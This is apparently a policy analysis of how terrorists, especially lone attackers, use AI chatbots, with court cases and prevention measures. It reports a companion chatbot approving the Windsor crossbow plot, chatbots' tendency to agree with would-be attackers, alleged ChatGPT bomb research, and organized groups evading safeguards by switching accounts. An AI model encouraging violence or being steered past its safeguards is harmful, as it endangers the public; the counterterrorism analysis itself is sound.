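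New members also need supervision and training from experienced people, who are already in short supply. A larger pool of applicants might include someone with a rare skill, but the group would have to recognize that person and trust them with sensitive work. Recruits who joined because of violent propaganda may also want more violence than their leaders think wise, which would make the agency problem worse.

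An insurgency that holds territory can absorb recruits more easily than a small cell can. It can watch them for months before giving them secrets, and use many of them for tasks that require little skill. It also loses fighters constantly and needs to replace them. If AI-made propaganda did bring in more people, the insurgency would probably benefit more than the cell.

A loose online movement doesn't need dependable members. By its own standards, its propaganda succeeds if one reader attacks without ever contacting anybody. This raises expected harm by increasing the number of attempts, without making any organization stronger.

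## Lone attackers and small cells

A person who attacks without ever contacting a group gets no orders or help from one. AI could supply some of that help, such as advice, encouragement and planning. It might therefore increase violence without strengthening any organization, and research on organizations alone would not capture that effect.

Lone attackers have carried out 93 percent of fatal attacks in the West in recent years, according to the 2025 Global Terrorism Index, a yearly survey, as reported by Fox News (2025). EU countries reported 45 attacks in 2025, including foiled and failed ones, and Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) attributes most attacks and plots that year to lone actors or small cells. According to ASIS International, these cells had mostly formed on their own initiative and used simple methods.

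### How often they succeed and how many they kill

When an attacker acts alone, few people can inform on the plot. In START's American data, lone wolves and possible lone wolves were about three times as likely as jihadist plotters in general to have some success.

*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), an official review of British terrorism law, cites government counts of nine attacks and 39 disrupted late-stage plots in roughly the five years to mid-2023. About 19 percent of these known attempts therefore got through. Lone attackers carried out nearly all of the nine attacks.

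But those nine attacks killed only six people in total, and organizations can kill far more. Hamas killed over 1,100 people in Israel on October 7, 2023, and a quarter of the world's terrorism deaths that year were in Burkina Faso, where jihadist insurgents are fighting the state.

Hamas governed a territory and had thousands of fighters, so a small cell is a fairer comparison for a lone attacker. The four men who attacked London in 2005 killed 52 people. A few lone attackers have killed about as many or more, including one who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and one who killed 51 in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The typical lone attacker kills few people or none, so the average depends heavily on these rare exceptions.

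A lone attacker can keep a plot secret more easily than a cell can, but lacks other people's skills. Suppose, with invented figures, that an undetected lone attacker has a 30 percent chance of carrying out an attack and an undetected cell of five has a 60 percent chance. If each of the other four members has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the plot, the cell's overall chance falls to 39 percent. The cell still does better, but AI that raised the lone attacker's chance to 40 percent would erase that advantage. The cell could use AI too, but it would gain less if its members already knew most of what the AI could tell them.

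### What a chatbot can replace

Before chatbots, some lone attackers got help from "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted them on social media and urged them to attack. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, thinks lone attackers have to some extent turned to AI for this support, though it has not replaced humans.

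| Help from an organization | Closest equivalent from a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Advice from people who have done the work | General advice that a beginner may be unable to check |
| An instructor who watches and corrects | Corrections based on what the user describes |
| Encouragement and a sense of belonging | Sympathetic conversation at any hour |
| Money, materials and a place to work | None |
| Leaders who forbid some attacks | Refusals, when safeguards work |

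Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism compares a chatbot to a "coach", which he considers much more worrying than a manual. A chatbot resembles a coach when it answers questions, but less so when it corrects mistakes, because a coach can see errors the student hasn't noticed. Someone working alone has to notice a problem and describe it accurately before a chatbot can help, which often takes tacit knowledge.

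Encouragement may be easier for AI to replace. CSIS describes how a chatbot could validate grievances, reduce a user's uncertainty and strengthen commitment over a long period. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online threats, similarly says that AI may speed someone's progress toward violence before any planning begins. An isolated person has no comrades to keep them going when they have doubts, so reassurance could matter more to them than to a group member.

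A chatbot could also reinforce those doubts, and Hall mentions proposals to use chatbots to talk extremists down. Hall found that off-the-shelf extremist chatbots would promote terrorism, but their answers depended overwhelmingly on what the user asked. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is dangerous when the user already wants to attack.

British police can charge people for holding certain instructional material, even if they have not attacked anyone. Hall thinks AI could lead to fewer of these prosecutions, because extremists who can ask a chatbot would have less use for collections of such material. The police would then lose a way to intervene early against people who have no accomplices to inform on them, although a saved conversation might provide other evidence.

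### Windsor, Delhi and Montreal

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In October 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for treason. He had told a companion chatbot called Sarai about the plan, and it replied, "That's very wise". These exchanges are part of the court case, so they are better established than most claims about AI in extremist plots.

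The chatbot's known contribution was encouragement, so it should be compared with a person rather than a search engine. Another extremist might have been just as approving, but a friend would probably have objected or told somebody. Chail also had poor mental health and described the plan to the chatbot as something he had already decided to do. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but the exchange doesn't show that the attempt depended on it.

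The Delhi bombing of November 2025 is a more serious case because people died and the main accused had links to an al-Qaeda affiliate. The Indian charge sheet reportedly alleges that he learned from ChatGPT and YouTube. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. That finding may rest on the same Indian investigation, so it may not be independent confirmation.

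If the allegation is true, the accused did not get all the instruction he wanted from his network, even though it included experienced militants. Contacting them may have been too risky, or nobody suitable may have been available. The use of YouTube suggests that at least some of the information was available without AI. ChatGPT could also have answered particular questions, but no public evidence establishes that the bombing would have failed without those answers.

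Police in Montreal arrested a minor on August 21, 2026. According to the RCMP's *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026), he was planning an attack at a school and allegedly used AI "in the potential planning". The investigation had begun a few weeks earlier with intelligence from the FBI. A police spokesman said the suspect sympathized with neo-Nazi ideology and had threatened Muslims, Haitians and LGBTQ people (Teraz.sk, *Kanadská polícia prekazila plánovaný útok na školu, upozornila naň FBI*, 2026). Rowe's *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI* (2026) reported on the day of the arrest that the suspect faced no charges yet and was due in youth court.

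The authorities have released too little about the Montreal case to compare the AI's help with help from other sources. The police's description would fit either a request for detailed planning help or a few general inquiries. The police also say the suspect posted threatening messages. Posting threats gives up much of the secrecy of acting alone, even if an AI system helps with the planning.

### Three cases from 2025

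Three other incidents drew attention in the first half of 2025. In January, a man died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas after using AI in his planning. In May, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June, a man arrested over an attack on the New York subway claimed that AI had helped him make the device.

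Wells drew on these three cases to judge that AI had not given attackers anything hard to get elsewhere. That is clearest for the Pirkkala manifesto, since a teenager can write one without AI. The New York case is the hardest to judge, because the man might have exaggerated the AI's role to seem less responsible, or might not have known what he could have found with an ordinary search.

The Montreal and Pirkkala cases both involve minors, and Hadley says a large share of the people radicalizing in Europe and the United States are teenagers or children. Minors usually have little money, few skills and no experienced contacts, so advice from AI could help them more than it would help an adult. They also tend to live with parents and attend school, so somebody may notice a change in their behavior.

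### Counting the cases

Hall wrote in his July 2025 report that Chail's was the only case he knew of worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. This was already out of date when the report came out, because the Las Vegas explosion had happened six months earlier.

Researchers have since found many more cases. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in October 2026, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It analyzes twelve plots in which chatbots played a part and compares them with experts' predictions. It covers operational use and excludes people who only made or spread propaganda.

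For *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) built a separate database of plots and attacks whose operational planning involved AI. The paper describes three uses: learning, picturing the planned attack, and refining tactics through conversation. Tech Against Terrorism's list of more than 30 cases is longer than ICCT's partly because it includes mass violence with no clear ideology. These lists probably overlap, so adding them together would count some cases twice.

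The totals also depend on how researchers classify motives and what they count as help. The nine British attacks include one on a Liverpool hospital in 2021, but police concluded after a two-year investigation that the attacker had most likely acted over a grievance about an asylum claim. The man suspected of starting the 2025 Palisades fire in California had asked ChatGPT for pictures of burning cities and about legal responsibility for a fire, but neither request would have helped anyone start one.

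Like court records, these lists overrepresent people who were caught and omit those whose use of AI never came to light. They also leave out people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help or argued against the plan. The missing cases could make AI look less or more dangerous than it is.

ICCT's count of eleven plots across two continents in almost two years may be lower than ordinary chatbot use would produce. If a third of would-be attackers used chatbots for research just because other people their age did, about 15 of the EU's 45 attacks in 2025 would have involved a chatbot. Either plotters avoid chatbots or, more likely, much of their use never becomes public.

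A list of AI-assisted plots also cannot establish whether AI makes plots more likely to succeed, because it includes no comparable plots without AI. Adding a comparison group would not help much yet, because there are so few AI-assisted plots. If 19 percent of plots get through without AI, as in the British figures, two or three out of twelve would be typical, and chance alone would produce four or more about one time in six. Even if AI doubled the success rate, researchers could easily fail to distinguish its effect from chance.

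### How much more competent could attackers become?

In the CSIS report, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". They argue that much of the information AI provides is already online, and that AI mainly organizes it, fits it to the user's situation and suggests ways around problems. But inexperienced attackers often fail while carrying out the attack, when advice is least useful. A year earlier, Hall suggested that the gains might be "incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers.

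The forecast includes no number, so it is hard to test. A modest increase could mean, for example, that AI had raised the share of British attempts that became attacks from 19 to 25 percent. The same 48 attempts would then have produced 12 attacks instead of nine and, at the same average number of deaths per attack, eight deaths instead of six.

That calculation holds the number of attempts constant, but encouragement from AI might increase it. If there had also been a quarter more attempts, they would have led to 15 attacks and ten deaths. Byman and Subrahmanian discuss encouragement separately and call it perhaps AI's most socially significant effect. Their forecast about competence could therefore be right even if total violence increased by more than "modest" suggests.

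Dass is more skeptical. He expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more frequent. European figures are consistent with this. ASIS International reports that attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while terrorism-related arrests rose from 449 to 486. The fall would be surprising if AI had caused a large surge in attempts, but better policing might have hidden a smaller increase. The attack totals also include foiled and failed attacks, so they are a poor measure of attackers' competence.

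The most important uncertainty is whether AI helps only the least capable attackers. Suppose attackers' competence follows a bell curve, and only those more than three standard deviations above the average can carry out a mass-casualty attack alone. If AI raised everyone's competence by a fifth of a standard deviation, each attacker would improve only slightly, but the share above that threshold would roughly double, from 0.13 to 0.26 percent. If AI helped only those near the bottom, that share would not change.

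Byman and Subrahmanian's forecast is closer to the second possibility. It is plausible for simple attacks, where a capable person already knows most of what a chatbot could provide, but less so for difficult ones, because Anthropic's test with trained biologists suggests that AI can improve skilled people's plans too. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about people who want mass deaths for their own sake than about ordinary terrorists, who usually have supporters they don't want to harm. A skilled person of that kind would be rare, and an average based on typical lone attackers would be almost useless for estimating what AI could do for them.

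## Where prevention has most effect

Nobody knows which groups or individuals AI will help most, so a preventive measure is worth more if it would stop many kinds of attacker. Each measure keeps some constraint in place, and if that constraint is a real bottleneck, the measure can matter a great deal even after AI has removed several other obstacles.

| Measure | Constraint it keeps in place | Who must act | Main cost |
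|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | Lack of skill | AI companies, outside testers | Refusing legitimate users |
| Detecting accounts and telling the police | Risk of exposure | AI companies, police | Privacy, wrongful suspicion |
| Limits on releasing open-weight models | Lack of skill | Developers, hosting sites, lawmakers | Less open research |
| Controls on dangerous materials | Lack of materials | Sellers, regulators | Burden on lawful buyers |
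| Action against trainers | Lack of skill | Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces | Harm to bystanders if force is used |
| Public tips | Risk of exposure | Families, friends, police | False accusations |
| Programs for people who leave | Lack of trustworthy members | Governments | Leniency toward offenders |
| Removing propaganda | Lack of attention | Online platforms, regulators | Limits on speech |

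### Testing safeguards against organized users

Safeguards probably matter most against a beginner working alone, who has nobody else to ask when a model refuses. Boko Haram's units could turn to their trainers instead.

Juelich therefore wants companies to prepare for organized opponents as well as isolated users. HSToday quotes Juelich's advice to test AI systems against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". This takes longer and costs more than asking each benchmark question once, and testers would have to repeat it for every important new model. The GAO investigation suggests that outside tests are worthwhile, since all four companies said they had improved their safeguards afterwards. A second round of tests would show how well those improvements worked.

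Experts also favor outside scrutiny. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Three drew over 60 percent agreement in all four areas of risk: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The survey recorded experts' expectations rather than measured results, and it predates most of the evidence on terrorist use.

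Safeguards can slow an organized group even if they don't stop it. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said Boko Haram saw a shortage of people skilled with AI as its main limitation in using it. A refusal that only a specialist can get around makes that shortage worse. It also keeps the group dependent on its trainers, whom intelligence agencies may be able to find.

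Juelich also proposes minimum safety standards for every provider, so that people refused help by one company can't get it from a less careful one. Companies may not agree on such standards by themselves, so governments may have to step in.

Stricter safeguards will block more people who have good reasons to ask, such as chemists, security engineers and researchers who study extremism. Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted organizations a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. But independent researchers and small charities may find it harder to qualify than large laboratories do.

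### Linked accounts and referrals to the police

Boko Haram's units had accounts with several AI companies, so each company would have seen only part of their activity. Juelich proposes an "AI threat fusion center" where companies and governments would combine their signals to recognize such activity as a single pattern.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a group has accounts with four companies, and each company has an independent 20 percent chance of recognizing the group. If the companies act separately, the chance that the group loses all four accounts is 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent. If they all act whenever one of them recognizes the group, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent.

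Mistakes would spread the same way. If each company wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless users, a harmless person with four accounts has a 1 percent chance of losing any given one. With automatic sharing, that person has about a 4 percent chance of losing all four. It is therefore better for a company to treat another company's warning as a reason to review the account than as grounds for a ban.

The fusion center is still a proposal, so there are no results to judge it by. Its nearest precedent is the database of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognize extremist material, but a fingerprint identifies a known file, and it is much easier to be sure about a file than about a person's intentions.

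Companies also have to decide when to tell the police. OpenAI has loosened its criteria for doing so since the Tumbler Ridge attack, but more referrals help only if the police have time to check them. Extra referrals also expose private conversations, many of which will turn out to be harmless.

More openness about referrals would make it easier to judge whether they justify the loss of privacy. According to GNET, transparency builds trust but can reveal sensitive security methods. Annual totals would reveal little about those methods. A company could publish how many people it referred for threats of violence, and the police could report how many of those referrals led to an investigation.

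### Models that anyone can download

No provider supervises people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, so the main point of control is the developer's decision whether to release it. Nobody can reliably recall a model once people have made copies.

Supervising every model is impractical. CSIS found 368,944 text-generating models on the hosting site Hugging Face on May 26, 2026, though many are presumably small or minor variations on one another. A new model weaker than those already online gives an attacker almost nothing new, so it makes sense to concentrate supervision on the few releases that would add something dangerous to what people can already download.

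In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps in the regulation of AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also warned that open-weight models create new concerns about uncontrolled harm. An opinion article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, argues only that the firms hosting these models should account for the risks "as best they can".

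Limiting the release of open-weight models has drawbacks. These models let independent researchers examine how AI works, and they let people keep sensitive data on their own machines. One country's rules don't bind developers elsewhere, so strict national limits might hold back local developers without making the models unavailable. CSIS warns that excessive restrictions could weaken democracies against authoritarian competitors.

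The known cases of terrorist use mostly involve commercial chatbots, so limits on open-weight models would mainly guard against a future shift to those models. The best reason to plan for that shift is Juelich's argument that even excellent safeguards offer little practical security if equally capable models are available without them.

### Materials

Even with an AI system's help, someone who wants to build a weapon has to get the materials. Britain has placed new duties on sellers of poisons and of chemicals that could be used to make explosives. Hall notes that these duties followed the 2017 Manchester Arena attack.

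In the five-stage example, suppose AI makes passing the first two stages certain, which raises the overall chance of success from 0.036 to 0.05. A control that halves the chance of passing any one later stage then lowers the overall chance to 0.025, which is less than it was before AI.

Juelich expects controls on materials and information to work best against individuals with few resources. They are less effective against a well-funded group, which higher costs and a greater risk of detection might deter better. Controls on sales also do little against an insurgency that takes its weapons from an army. ISIS captured large numbers of tanks and anti-aircraft systems in 2014 and 2015, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Guarding military stores limits such groups' access to weapons, as controls on sellers do for individuals.

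Controls on materials are irrelevant to attacks with knives and vehicles. Where they do apply, the case for them rests more on reasoning than on measured results, because a would-be attacker who gives up when a seller refuses may never appear in any dataset. The controls burden lawful buyers, who face delays and questions, and small shops that have to train their staff.

### The people who teach

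Boko Haram learned to use AI from visiting trainers, so stopping such visits could keep other groups from gaining the same skills. Juelich recommends that security agencies trace who is training which groups and how the expertise spreads. Some of the contacts outside Nigeria who helped Boko Haram with its accounts may live where police can arrest them.

Al-Shabaab, a jihadist group in Somalia, seems to be behind Boko Haram in its use of AI. Tricia Bacon, who has studied terrorist alliances and recently returned from Mogadishu, gives two reasons in the podcast by Byman and colleagues. American air strikes make the group's leaders wary of phones and the internet, and any organization struggles to absorb two new technologies at once. The other new technology is drones, which Bacon says al-Shabaab has learned about from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Members who trained there are now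 teaching others.

If Bacon is right, ordinary military pressure can slow the spread of AI even though it isn't aimed at AI. But Bacon admits not knowing everything al-Shabaab is doing, and warns that the same pressure may eventually push the group to innovate. Air strikes can also kill bystanders and give the group new grievances to exploit, so al-Shabaab's slowness to adopt AI is a poor argument for more strikes.

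Arresting a trainer is more useful early, because a group's leaders keep what they have already learned. Training may also matter less as AI systems become easier to use. Agencies need people who understand both the groups and the technology. Bacon doubts that an ordinary terrorism analyst can keep up with both and wants American intelligence agencies to hire AI specialists to work with their analysts, but these specialists can earn six or seven figures elsewhere.

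### Tips and ways out

People close to a plotter are still one of the best sources of warning. The police will depend more on parents, teachers and friends as AI replaces some accomplices.

However, public vigilance can lead to false accusations. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, people investigating online falsely named Sunil Tripathi, a student at Brown University, as a suspect. According to CSIS, the claim spread through social and traditional media and led to attempts at a crowdsourced manhunt. A private report to trained staff carries much less risk of this if they check it quickly.

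Many of the people the authorities worry about are young. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) again listed the role of children among the main features of British terrorism. Parents may hesitate to report a child if they expect a prosecution. The government has proposed Youth Diversion Orders for people aged 21 and under in terrorism-related cases, an idea that grew out of one of Hall's earlier recommendations. The orders would steer young people away from offending while protecting the public.

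It is less clear what such a program should contain. Police in Northern Ireland told Hall that sports and outdoor activities don't always appeal to young people involved in terrorism. They also thought programs designed to change the beliefs of Islamist extremists were unsuitable for children who were not mainly attracted by ideology. Chatbots might also be a way to reach these young people. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) considers AI companions as an opportunity for intervention as well as a risk.

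Offering adult members a way out can damage the group they leave. In the 1980s, hundreds of people gave Italian authorities information in exchange for reduced sentences. Members also find it harder to trust each other when they fear that a comrade may accept such an offer. However, these offers can seem unjust to victims. Italy was also making arrests at the time, so the reduced sentences account for only part of the damage to the groups.

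People who leave a group can also reveal how it uses AI, as Juelich's interviewees did. Governments could routinely ask people leaving other groups how those groups use it. That would cost little and help establish whether Boko Haram's use of AI is typical.

### Removing propaganda

Removing propaganda makes it harder for groups to get people's attention. Platforms can already recognize files they have seen before, but Hall is less sure that AI can identify new terrorist material without extensive training and oversight.

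Some platforms have very few people to moderate content. In December 2023 TikTok had about 650 French-speaking moderators for 22.7 million monthly users in France, or about one for every 35,000. Telegram had about 50 full-time employees of any kind in 2024, and close to 900 million users. Hall doubts that moderators or software could apply British terrorism law correctly, since that means judging a person's state of mind and possible defenses. Hall expects platforms to remove terrorist material for breaking a simpler rule, such as a ban on violent content.

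Removing propaganda probably has a modest benefit, because the evidence that propaganda by itself causes attacks is weak. Removal efforts can also take down news reports and research that contain the same images.

Giving charities, researchers and journalists better access to monitoring tools might achieve more for the money. Hall complains that they lost free tools when X withdrew one in 2023 and Meta discontinued another in 2024. British law doesn't require companies to provide such tools for free.

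### What the law and voluntary commitments require

As home secretary, Mahmood (2025) agreed with Hall in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that existing British laws generally apply when someone intends to use generative AI for terrorism. These laws are harder to apply to "upstream" people such as developers and data engineers. A developer may build a tool that terrorists find useful without sharing their aims.

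Hall considered chatbot radicalization the most difficult problem. After weighing the case for and against banning AI tools designed to stir up race hatred, Hall recommended that the government consider a new offense based on such hatred. One difficulty with a ban is that prosecutors would need good evidence of the maker's purpose, because a general-purpose model can produce hateful text even if nobody designed it to. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reported that the scale of the threat still seemed uncertain when Hall made the recommendation in July 2025. Mahmood agreed to include the recommendation in the government's wider work on AI legislation.

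In March 2026 the government proposed a faster route, which would let ministers amend any part of the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit serious offenses. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, responded the next day in *Round 2* (2026). Hall accepted that such powers might be justified because the technology changes so fast, but objected that members of Parliament could only accept or reject each regulation, not amend it, and might have to rely on briefings from the government or lobbyists. The wording was so broad that ministers could in principle create new criminal offenses, and Hall wanted the bill to rule that out.

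Hall also warned against expecting too much from new rules. A service may ignore them, and the regulator, Ofcom, then has to notice, choose to investigate and get the service to change, all of which takes time. In a hypothetical case where Ofcom noticed 60 percent of violations, investigated half of those and succeeded in 80 percent of its investigations, it would correct only 24 percent of violations. This suggests that paying for enforcement could do as much good as passing another law.

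Rupert Jones, a former judge, now has the job of advising on these questions. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) announced on November 16 that Jones would succeed Hall and also review the laws on hostile states. Two parliamentary committees have asked for stronger rules. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the current law "patchy and confused" and calls for responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to access models. A law that required reporting incidents to a regulator would not necessarily require reporting users to the police.

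Prevention in the United States depends heavily on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord's effect on terrorist misuse will depend on what the auditors examine. Audits that included tests against organized users would come close to what Juelich recommends, but just checking that a company has a safety team would achieve little.

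Hall thinks experience has shown that technology companies can't be relied on to police themselves. But companies have a selfish reason to act early. Breaking Defense warns that if they neglect the risk of conventional attacks, a major AI-enabled attack could bring the heavy-handed regulation they want to avoid. Hall says the impulse to legislate after an attack is often irresistible. Lawmakers are likely to write better-considered rules before an attack than after one.

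### Protecting people from the remedies

Some of the most important recommendations would restrain governments rather than terrorists. In the CSIS report, Byman and Subrahmanian set out five priorities:

- independent audits of the claims that companies make about the counterterrorism systems they sell to governments
- permanent arrangements for AI companies and governments to share information, assess threats and handle crises
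- rigorous testing for chemical and biological risks, and some obligation on companies to build safeguards, with independent audits that aim to improve them rather than to punish
- open oversight, judicial review and accountability for AI surveillance
- attention to the grievances, conflicts and failures of government behind extremism, which AI does not replace

Somalia shows why the fourth matters. According to Bacon, the government has installed cameras across Mogadishu that use AI to monitor vehicles, which has greatly reduced al-Shabaab's ability to use car bombs in the city. The government is also about to start monitoring social media in Somali. Bacon expects such tools to spread from counterterrorism to politics and says they are already becoming instruments of broader repression. When a government runs such a system itself, no AI company is in a position to restrict how it is used.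 Extremists may also find it easier to recruit people who suffer under that system.

Wrongful suspicion is also a danger in established democracies, where a person may never learn that a threat score about them exists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights, and that the risks are especially high for groups that already face discrimination. An audit before purchase could catch some errors and judicial review could correct others, but a wrongly accused person has to know about the decision before they can use either.

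Money and staff are limited, so an agency that moves its best analysts to AI has fewer people watching everything else. Agencies can best protect against this by preferring measures that would be useful even if AI turned out to matter little.

### Where the most is gained

By that standard, the strongest case is for encouraging tips and following them up quickly. Several datasets covering decades of plots support this approach, although they can't show how many tips a particular program would add. AI can help the police follow up faster by sorting the tips.

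Controls on dangerous materials come next for lone attackers and small cells. The reasoning for these controls is sound, but there is little direct evidence of how many attacks they prevent. They also don't prevent the simplest attacks, which are the most common kind by people acting alone.

For large organizations, acting against trainers looks more promising than relying on safeguards alone. The evidence is mainly one interview study, supported by older research on training camps and by Bacon's observations in Somalia. It is strong enough to justify tracing trainers' networks, which agencies can do at modest cost, but not a military campaign.

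Safeguards deserve the most effort where a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Outside tests with organized users would cost companies little compared with what they spend developing models, and the results would replace some of the guesswork about how well safeguards work. Sharing warnings between companies is also worth trying on a small scale, with an appeals process from the start, since nobody yet knows whether it would catch more extremists than innocent users.
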